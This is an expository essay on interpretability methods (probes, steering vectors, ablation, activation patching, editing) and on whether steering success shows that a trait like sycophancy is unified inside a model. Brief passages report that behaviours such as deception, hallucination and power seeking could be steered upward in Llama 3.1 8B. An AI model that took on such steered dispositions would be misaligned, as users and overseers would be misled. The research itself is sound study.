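# What an intervention's success rate reveals about how a model represents a trait

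## How a trait is read, steered and edited inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes long lists of intermediate numbers from a prompt, then uses the last of these to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers use the intermediate numbers to detect whether a model is about to refuse a request, and alter them to make refusals more or less common. They do the same with honesty and with sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing with them too much. A trait is a behavioural disposition of this kind that has a name in ordinary words.

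The methods work far better on some traits than on others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied one procedure to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each behaviour, they added a vector to the model's intermediate numbers (its activations) while it wrote, and a second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. Personality traits such as extraversion averaged 90.8. Impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie averaged only 51.4, although the model could do them, averaging 89.1 when given a plain written instruction instead. Hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to steer, which suggested to Bas and Novak that these have "distinct, coherent representations in the activation space".

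A trait that is easy to change may be one thing inside the model, and a trait that resists change may be spread over many parts of the network. But "one thing" has several senses, and a score of 90.8 is primarily a judge model's rating of some text. To assess these inferences, one needs to know what researchers do to the network and what they measure afterwards.

One example can illustrate all the tools. A user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for its own answer. The model can agree (5) or correct the user (6). The example comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which counts the 5 as sycophantic only if the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested a different answer. This condition keeps arithmetic mistakes from being counted as sycophancy.

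### Activations and layers

The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position. Both modules add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic, which in shortened form is

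h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An activation, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and typically consists of several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

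At the end of the user's question, a single activation may contain information about the claimed 5, the correct 6, the conflict between them, and the prompt's language and tone. Usually no single number in that activation represents agreement, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of activations along which a trait may vary.

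### The difference-in-means vector

The commonest way to find a direction is to average and subtract. Take many prompts with false sums, record the activation at a fixed layer and position, and sort the records by whether the model agreed or corrected. The difference-in-means vector is

v = (average h where the model agrees) − (average h where it corrects).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two agreeing cases have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two correcting cases have (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). Then v = (3, 4), and dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·r measures how far along this direction an activation lies. It is 6.4 and 9.2 for the agreeing cases, and 1.4 and 4.2 for the correcting ones.

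The vector contains every average difference between the two groups. If the agreeing replies also tended to praise the user, v would include praise too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination by factors that happen to occur together in the data, and it is why Vennemeyer and colleagues vary praise independently of agreement. Bas and Novak instead contrasted types of prompt. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. Their vectors separate a model under one type of prompt from the same model under the other, which may or may not be the same as separating spontaneous displays of a trait from its absence.

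### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a trait from activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to classify the labelled examples with as few errors as possible. The difference-in-means vector r can also classify examples, without training, by using h·r as the score.

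A probe's accuracy, the share of its classifications that are correct, depends on how common each label is. In one of the labelling tasks in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a single label covers 86 per cent of the words, so a probe that ignored the activations and always gave that label would be 86 per cent accurate.

AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, avoids the problem. Suppose the probe gives two new agreeing cases 7 and 4, and two new correcting cases 5 and 1. The agreeing case scores higher in three of the four possible agreeing-correcting pairs (all but 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of labels.

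Both measures are based on how often activations are sorted correctly, not on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe could therefore detect agreement almost perfectly from a signal that does not help produce the 5.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs:

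h' = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the two-number example, α = 1 moves the average correcting activation from (2, 2) to (5, 6), which is the average agreeing activation. α = 3 moves it to (11, 14), far from anything in the sample, and a real model's output may well stop making sense at such strengths. The experimenter also chooses the layer, the token positions and the examples used to compute v. Steerability, meaning how far a trait's measured expression moves, therefore depends on both the trait and the procedure.

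Researchers score the result in several ways. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a fixed rule for agreement and report the share of replies that echo a false claim. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) samples 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and has a judge model mark the concept as present or absent. Bas and Novak's judge gives a grade out of 100. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) have a judge give each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. They then take the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a reply that is full of the concept but unreadable scores zero.

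These choices can change how the same text is scored. Suppose the steered model replies that the user may well be right about 5, though its own answer is 6. Under a rule based only on the final answer, this counts as a correction and steering has failed. A judge grading sycophancy out of 100 might give it 40. The 90.8 for personality traits was measured under steering, and a model that already sounds agreeable and conscientious would get much of that score without it. Measuring how far steering moved the model therefore requires subtracting its score without steering.

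### Ablation

Steering adds to a direction. Ablation removes it, in order to test whether the behaviour depends on it. For a unit vector r,

h' = h − (h·r)r.

The average agreeing activation (5, 6) has h·r = 7.8, and subtracting 7.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24). The average correcting activation (2, 2) has h·r = 2.8, and subtracting 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.32, −0.24). The two averages are now equal, and every activation has h·r = 0.

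Researchers measure how much less often the model agrees with false sums after the ablation than before it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the method to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it. Any damage can cause a deficit, so Elazar and colleagues also remove an equal number of random directions and check whether removing the chosen ones does more harm. To find the chosen directions, they train a probe, remove the direction it found, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until a linear probe can do no better than always giving the most common label.

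A null result is hard to interpret. If agreement persists after the ablation, the direction may have been irrelevant, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. A positive result is also hard to interpret. In the example, the correcting cases average 2.8 along r, but ablation sets the value to 0, where neither group was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, similarly object to setting whole activations to zero, because zero is not a special value for the network. They generally prefer to insert values that the model computed on another input.

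### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, or activation patch, researchers run the model on a source prompt and save an activation. They then run it on a second prompt, the base, and overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one. Finally, they compare the output with the model's ordinary answer to the base prompt.

Suppose the user falsely claims 5 in the base prompt and the model answers 5. In the source prompt, the user correctly claims 6. If the patch changes the answer to 6, the activation carried something that differs between the prompts, which could be the number the user named or whether the claim is true. A source prompt in which the user claims 7 helps separate the two, because the claim is still false and only the number changes. If the patched model now answers 7, the activation carried the user's number. If it still answers 5, the truth of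 the claim becomes the better candidate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general point with landmarks. Patching from a sentence about the Louvre into one about the Colosseum finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds where it stores the language.

A patch can also replace part of an activation. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, gives an example that swaps three chosen dimensions and leaves the rest alone. One can equally swap only the component along r:

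h' = h + (s·r − h·r)r,

where s is the activation from the source run. With h = (5, 6) and s = (3, 3), the coordinate along r drops from 7.8 to 4.2 and h becomes (2.84, 3.12). Steering would have shifted that coordinate by an amount the experimenter picked, and ablation would have set it to zero. The interchange gives it a value that the model itself produced, although the combination with the rest of h may still be new to the network.

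The simplest success rate is the share of outputs flipped. It is a coarse one. Suppose the logit for "5" exceeds the logit for "6" by 4. A patch that narrows the gap by 3 flips nothing and counts as a failure, while one that narrows it by 4.1 counts as a complete success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore favour the logit difference itself, with a warning that a patch which merely damages the model can also narrow the gap. (Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure from the theory of causal abstraction, is stricter than a count of flips, since the output has to match the prediction of a simpler causal model.)

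The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from an agreeing run into a correcting run tests whether it is sufficient for agreement, and replacing it with the activation from a correcting run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce agreement, copying either one into a correcting run would make the model agree, but overwriting only one of them in an agreeing run would not stop it from agreeing.

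### Editing the weights

The interventions described so far affect only the run in which they are made. Editing changes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which affects every later run. Barez and colleagues name ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as methods for editing facts. These methods first use interventions on activations to find the MLP blocks that matter most for recalling a fact, then modify those blocks.

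One way to edit a trait is to make an ablation permanent. This involves replacing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW), and likewise removing the component along r from the token vectors and any constant terms. Because the residual stream is a sum, the coordinate h·r stays at zero in every layer if nothing writes along r.

Researchers usually score an edit by the share of cases in which the edited model gives the intended answer, preferably also when the question is reworded and without changes to unrelated answers. This score is fairly well defined for a fact, because there is one new answer to look for. An edit against sycophancy has to work wherever a user might be wrong, so its score depends heavily on which of those situations the tester includes. For example, a test that covers only false sums could miss that the model still agrees when a user calls a bad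 poem good.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Difference-in-means vectors, linear probes, steering and directional ablation all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Methods that swap a whole activation or edit a fact don't require this assumption. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for steering vectors and distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Under the strong form, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight is the strength of that feature. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and good counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as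 an approximation that holds in some settings. *Causal Abstraction* considers it too restrictive to build into a general theory.

"Linear" also refers to more than one property. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple probe can read the concept, moving the activations along a direction can steer the output, and activations are additive mixtures of such directions. A trait can have the first property without the second, because if later layers don't use the direction a probe has found, adding to it won't change the output.

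Even where the hypothesis holds, the directions for different features can overlap. Models appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose praise lies along (1, 0) in the two-number example. Adding v = (3, 4) to produce agreement also raises the reading for praise by 3, and an experimenter who scored only agreement would not notice. The hypothesis also allows a trait to have more than one direction. Barez and colleagues note that a vector which steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only such vector, or capture all of how the model represents refusal.

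## What it means for a trait to be unified or fragmented

Successfully steering a model's refusal does not show that the model represents refusal as one thing. A trait could be "one thing" in the sense that it has one direction in activation space, one variable causes every display of it, one direction works in every domain, or the model has no second copy of it. A trait can be unified in any one of these senses and fragmented in the other three.

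### One direction

A trait is geometrically unified if the activations for answers that show it differ from the activations for answers that don't along a single direction. To test this, researchers take each false sum and subtract the activation for an answer that corrects it from the activation for an answer that agrees with it. They usually compare the resulting differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If every difference has a cosine near 1 with the average difference, one direction describes the trait well on those examples.

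A single direction may only describe a trait. Suppose every false sum gives the same difference vector, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that agreement about bad poems lies along a different direction, and that a second signal elsewhere in the network carries the same information about the sums. Agreement with false sums then has a single direction but none of the other kinds of unity.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that a model's activations can vary systematically with a quantity in a way that has little effect on the model's predictions of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a ring. Mentioning an hour shifts them along the ring, early hours towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The shift is at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. When Gupta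 and colleagues pushed activations along the ring, the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure hardly changed. Pushing them along a displacement outside the plane of the ring moved the prediction by one to two hours.

### One causal variable

A trait is causally unified if every manifestation of it passes through one variable. If agreement is unified, for example, setting that variable changes agreement about sums, poems and politics alike. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network implements a simple causal model if interventions on parts of the network have the same effects as interventions on the matching variables. For such a part to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, which is all a probe tests. The system must also use that information in the task, and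 the part must be able to get the property wrong.

The part of a network that matches a trait may not be a neuron or a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers found no set of neurons that represented whether the objects in a pair match, but they found this variable after rotating the space of activations. Whether a trait looks unified or fragmented therefore depends partly on which ways of redescribing the activations researchers allow.

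The part doesn't have to be a direction, either. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires counting the characters in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve in six dimensions, even though a linear probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average for one count with the average for another, within those six dimensions, the model changed its decision about breaking the line. The count is one quantity that the model uses, but it has no single direction. Because the curve twists, the step from 40 characters to 45 points a different way from the step from 100 to 105, and a vector made for one would be wrong for the other. *Not All Language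 Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports a similar case, in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of weekdays and months to do calendar arithmetic.

Causal unity in an undamaged model also doesn't determine what happens after damage. All of a trait's manifestations may normally depend on one variable, but another variable may be able to replace it if the first is damaged.

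### One direction across domains

Philosophers have long argued about how general people's traits are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, a global trait such as honesty or courage should show in every relevant situation. Someone who eats moderately at home but not at airports would lack the global trait of moderation. Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on psychology experiments to argue that few people have global traits.

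In a model, the counterpart of a unified trait is a direction that researchers find in one domain and that also works in others. A claim that a direction works has to specify the tool, such as a probe that reads the trait or steering that changes the model's behavior. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that separates truth from falsehood in every domain they tested, but steering along it made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. They also found further directions, at right angles to one another, that were accurate across all the domains. The first direction was therefore general for reading truth, but it had no causal role and was not unique.

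A mechanism can also be general and causally unified without being a single direction. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines how a model keeps track of a flower's colour when it differs between a painting, Alice's beliefs and yesterday's garden. It traces this ability to one subspace of a few dimensions, shared across the types of context.

At the other extreme, Howe and Wingate (2026) show in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that a model can learn parallel representations of one concept, for example one for English and one for Swahili. They found that early multilingual learning in small models was almost entirely compartmentalised. Each representation could have a coherent direction, and an experimenter who tested only in English would see no sign of the Swahili one.

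### No second copy

The copies that Howe and Wingate describe serve different inputs, but a model can also hold a second copy that serves the same input, which is called redundancy. The standard example is the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". Three attention heads (units within the attention modules) contribute heavily to producing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit for "Mary" exceeds that for "John" by 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the primary heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

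Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model. Finding the backup requires removing the primary components first. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts setting a component to zero and setting it to its average on one scale of ablation size, or dose, and warns that some apparent self-repair depends on the size of the dose.

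A trait can lack backups and still be fragmented in every other sense. Suppose agreement and praise each depend on one component with no backup, and the two components have different directions and serve different situations. Sycophancy would then have no redundancy, but also no common direction or cause, and no generality. This is plausible, since Vennemeyer and colleagues steered agreement and praise separately.

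### From steerability to unity

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, come close to inferring unity from steerability. They steered Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. On average, steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Steering worked better where the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, so they suggest that steering is unreliable when the model lacks "a coherent direction" for the behaviour. This makes sense because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains, steering adds the same vector to every input, so it approximates the ideal change well only if that change is roughly the same for every input.

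This result runs from geometry to steerability. The tempting inference runs the other way:

1. Under the same procedure, trait A moves more than trait B.
2. The best explanation is that the model represents A more coherently than B.
3. A coherently represented trait is unified, and an incoherently represented one is fragmented.
4. Therefore A is unified and B is fragmented.

There is also a converse, from failure to fragmentation:

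1. The procedure fails to move trait B.
2. If B were unified, the procedure would have found it and moved it.
3. Therefore B is fragmented.

Even if all the main argument's premises about A and B are true, they imply only that A is more coherent than B, not that A is unified. For example, if the average cosine is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, A is more coherent, but 0.5 is still too low to call A a single direction.

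A difference in success rate between two traits may come from the test. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether option A or option B showed the target behaviour. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. This letter preference could account for part of a gap between two traits. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) excludes prompts that elicit the concept without steering, so that a high baseline doesn't count as success.

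Steering success might be better explained by a concept's alignment with the output than by its coherence. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's own final conversion into logits to activations from intermediate layers and checked how often the correct word ranked first. Across 24 simple concepts, the best layer's accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering on continents raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in Llama 8B, while steering on concepts involving odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. Whether a number is odd is hardly a scattered concept, but the model may not represent it at the point of intervention, or may represent it in a form that does not align with the output.

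*When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that low-level concepts such as emoji use and punctuation style were consistently harder to steer than more abstract ones. If steerability measured how unified a trait is, emoji use would have to be more fragmented than the abstract concepts, which is hard to believe.

A vector may also have a coherent meaning that differs from the trait it was built to represent. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many vectors for correctness, safety or bias track how probable the model already finds an answer. They built a vector to favour correct answers, but in Gemma 3 4B it favoured whichever answer the model already found more probable, even when that answer was wrong. An experimenter who tested only questions where the model already favoured the correct answer would have reported a successful intervention on correctness.

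Interference from other concepts could explain B's poor result too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that even logically independent concepts must overlap in activation space. If so, steering can be erratic no matter how good the vector is.

Braun and colleagues measured only geometric coherence, which is weak evidence that a trait has a unique steering direction. In their own results, vectors computed from the same questions with different prompt styles had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 but steered about equally well. The link between geometry and steerability may not hold in general. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with better-separated activations were easier to steer, but Bas and Novak found that separation did not predict success across their 50 behaviours.

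A procedure's failure to move B is evidence of fragmentation only if the procedure would have moved B had the trait been unified. This assumption is the weak point of the inference. Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for behaviours they could not steer. The dataset may have been too small or too poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or the behaviour may correspond to several separate ones inside the model. Only the last explanation involves fragmentation. Ying and colleagues object to a similar inference about probes. They argue that a probe's failure in a new domain doesn't show that no general direction exists, because researchers may have failed to find it.

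### A fragmented trait that steers better

A toy model shows that the inference can fail even with perfect measurement. Suppose a trait consists of k separate features, with directions f₁ to f_k that have length 1 and are all at right angles. The examples show the features equally often, so the averaged vector, rescaled to length 1, is

v = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / √k.

Adding v moves the activation along each of the trait's k features by v·fᵢ = 1/√k. If the trait is unified, k = 1 and the activation moves a full step along its one feature. With two features, such as agreement and praise, it moves 0.71 of a step along each, and with four it moves half a step along each. In this case fragmentation weakens steering, as intuition suggests.

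If the later layers amplify the two features twofold and leave the unified trait unchanged, each feature moves 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41, and the fragmented trait outscores the unified one. A trait split into k features outscores a unified trait whenever its relative amplification exceeds √k. Unequal amplification is realistic. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

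Scoring can have the same effect without any amplification. A judge who adds agreement and praise would give the fragmented trait a score of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.

The toy model also shows that the cosine test can miss a split in a trait. If half of the examples show agreement and half show praise, each difference has a cosine of 0.71 with v, which hints at the split. If every example shows both, every difference is f₁ + f₂ and the cosine is 1, so the trait would look completely unified geometrically even though its two parts are independent.

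Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Nora Belrose's result that even when the labels mix distinct phenomena, a difference-in-means vector still overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of them. One coarse vector can therefore shift several features at once, which probably explains why researchers could steer "sycophancy" before anyone separated its parts.

### How much a success is worth

How far a successful intervention should change one's mind depends on how often fragmented traits would also pass the test. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

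odds of unity after the result = odds before × P(result given unity) / P(result given fragmentation).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that steering succeeds with probability 0.9 if the trait is unified and 0.75 if it is fragmented. A success then multiplies the odds that the trait is unified by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, which should raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. Doubling the odds would take four independent successes, and applying the same vector to 200 prompts does not provide 200 independent successes.

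On these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which lowers the probability that the trait is unified from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. But this depends on unified traits rarely failing, and Billa's results on odd and even numbers are a reason to doubt that. If unified traits succeed only 80 per cent of the time, the ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the probability falls only to 44 per cent.

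Success is stronger evidence that a trait is unified when the intervention would usually fail on a fragmented trait. Suppose a vector computed from false sums also stops the model from praising bad poems. If the probability of this is 0.6 when one direction serves both domains and 0.1 when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favor of a shared direction, although success was less likely to begin with.

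Which test to choose depends on the sense of unity at issue, because each makes different predictions when it holds on its own:

| Sense of unity | Steering | Ablation | Probe transfer | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: one direction | One vector shifts the tested examples the same way; behaviour follows only if the model uses the direction | The linear signal disappears; behaviour may not change | High among examples that share the direction | No prediction unless the model uses the direction |
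| Causal: one variable | Setting the variable changes every manifestation, but this may take more than one vector | All manifestations weaken together, unless a backup takes over | No firm prediction, since the variable may lie on a curve | One change to the variable affects every manifestation, barring backups |
| Generality: one direction across domains | A vector from one domain works in others, if the generality extends to steering | Effects appear in every domain, if the model uses the direction | High across domains | An edit from one domain carries over, if the model uses the direction |
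| Non-redundancy: no second copy | No prediction | What the ablation removes does not recover | No prediction | The old behaviour does not return through a backup |

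## Why some traits are easier to steer than others

Inferring unity from steerability is reasonable, because a single vector should work best where every input needs roughly the same change. Differences in steerability also look too regular to be noise. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen 14B, a model from a different developer. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from seven styles of prompt and found that the vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, with correlations across datasets often above 0.8. So something about the behaviours, or about the datasets that define them, makes some of them easy to steer, and it could be unity or one of several other things.

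### Directional agreement

The best evidence for unity comes from the differences between individual pairs of activations. One of the thesis's 36 multiple-choice datasets asks whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun appended the letter of the impatient answer in one run and the letter of the patient answer in another, then subtracted the second activation at that letter from the first. The steering vector v is the average of 250 such differences, d₁ to d₂₅₀. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and that vector:

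agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v).

Suppose trait A has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and trait B has (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both pairs average to (2, 0), so the two traits get the same steering vector. The agreement is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 for A and 2/√40 ≈ 0.32 for B. Adding (2, 0) to an example misses the change it needs by 1 unit for A and by 6 units for B.

Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer test questions on which steering backfired. In the six most steerable datasets, steering backfired on 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions, depending on prompt style. In the six least steerable, it backfired on about half, as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

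Agreement measures unity in the geometric sense, but it depends on the examples as well as the trait. Braun also computed vectors from prompts that explicitly told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. This raised agreement so much that the vector from a small share of the data had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all of it, but these vectors did not steer clearly better than the others. One likely reason is that an identical instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, however the model represents the behaviour. Agreement therefore predicts which behaviours will be easy to steer under one style of prompt, but increasing it does not make a behaviour easier to steer, so it looks more like a symptom of steerability than a cause.

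### Fifty behaviours under one procedure

Bas and Novak covered a wider range of behaviours. They compared the average score for each category under steering with the score the same model got from a plain written instruction:

| Category | Steering | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
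| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Even in its two best categories, steering beat an instruction by only two or three points. Bas and Novak attribute the pattern to a difference between dispositions and knowledge. They argue that a vector can change how the model talks but cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. On this account, impersonations are hard to steer because they require knowledge, whether or not the model represents each one as a single thing. But Bas and Novak also chose public figures because they combine speaking style, expertise and biography, so impersonations could also be hard to steer because the model represents those parts separately. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

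The result also depends on the steering strength, which Bas and Novak varied from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait rose at low strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Some of the apparent successes may just be damage to the model. Steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points relative to prompting, but a model that can no longer follow the conversation would plausibly make things up whether or not it has a direction for hallucination.

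The study also ranks the categories in two conflicting ways. By average score, personality traits come first and archetypes third. By peak score, archetypes and style cues (such as double spacing) come first, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peak lower and decay earlier. A curve that peaks lower and decays earlier should also have a lower average, so both rankings can hold only if the experiments behind them differed, such as in the strengths or prompts used. Any inference that personality traits are more unified than archetypes therefore depends on which ranking is used.

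In January 2026 Bas and Novak retitled the paper *What Can We Actually Steer?*, dropping the contrast between traits and facts from the title. The new abstract still includes the inverted U. It also still reports that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045), which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the unity explanation.

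### Why the two studies need not conflict

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* treats this null result as evidence against Braun's geometric predictors, but steerability could depend heavily on directional agreement and not at all on separation. These are different quantities. In the example above, traits A and B have the same separation, 2, but very different agreement. Multiplying all of A's differences by ten would raise its separation to 20 and leave its agreement at 0.89.

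Braun's thesis has a second predictor, which is different again. It divides the gap between the two groups of activations, measured along the steering direction, by their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋)).

A gap of 4 gives d′ = 4 if each group has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 if each has a standard deviation of 8. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the activations for the two answers overlapped considerably along the steering direction, but trained classifiers found other directions along which they hardly overlapped.

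This reconciliation is incomplete. Bas and Novak describe their separation measure once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If they used trait scores, their null result isn't about geometry. Braun's more steerable datasets also had larger activation differences on average. The studies also measured different outcomes. Braun measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers, while Bas and Novak averaged a judge's scores.

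### Alignment with the output

A direction can be perfectly consistent and still fail to steer, because the rest of the network has to turn it into words. Billa's predictor, linear accessibility, concerns this step. It is the accuracy of the model's final conversion into logits when applied at an intermediate layer.

The reasoning behind it is simple. Call the final conversion C. If C is roughly linear, adding a steering vector d to an activation h gives

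C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering towards a word should then work when C(d) gives that word a high score. In three models, the target word's score had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect of steering. Accessibility had a higher correlation, 0.86 to 0.91 across the 24 concept families.

A probe could detect a concept at layers where steering had no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a trained probe classified activations with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa also tried to steer answers about London towards Paris. At layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same procedure had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network. A researcher who tried only the middle layer, a common choice, might have concluded that the concept was too scattered to steer.

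A trait may therefore be easy to steer because it is accessible, rather than because the model represents it as a single variable. A trait made of several independent parts could be highly accessible if every part were aligned with the output, and a trait with a single variable could be inaccessible if later layers still had to convert that variable into a form the output could use.

However, the correlation fell to 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero, across concepts that Billa had not matched for format and number of answers. Concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect also account for part of the high correlation. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. Gender was an exception, with an accessibility of 0.50 but a gain of only 0.012 in the probability of "she", which Billa attributes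 to the word's already high probability of about 0.4. All 24 families have answers one token long, but no single token expresses sycophancy. Apart from a preliminary test on refusal, there is therefore little evidence about how well the measure works for traits.

### Directions that change with context

Low directional agreement can have two quite different sources, and only one of them is a fact about the trait. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated them for 20 concepts, including apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. They then compared the average cosine between differences from the same question (γ) with the average cosine between all differences (A). They call the ratio concept granularity:

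G = γ / A.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and A is 0.4, so G = 2. The prompts give similar directions for any one question, but that direction rotates from question to question. If γ and A are both 0.4, then G = 1. Overall agreement is just as low, but now the prompts give different directions even for a single question. Robertson and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement partly to estimation error, which better prompts can reduce. Rotation across questions is harder to remove, because any single vector has to be a compromise between the directions for different questions.

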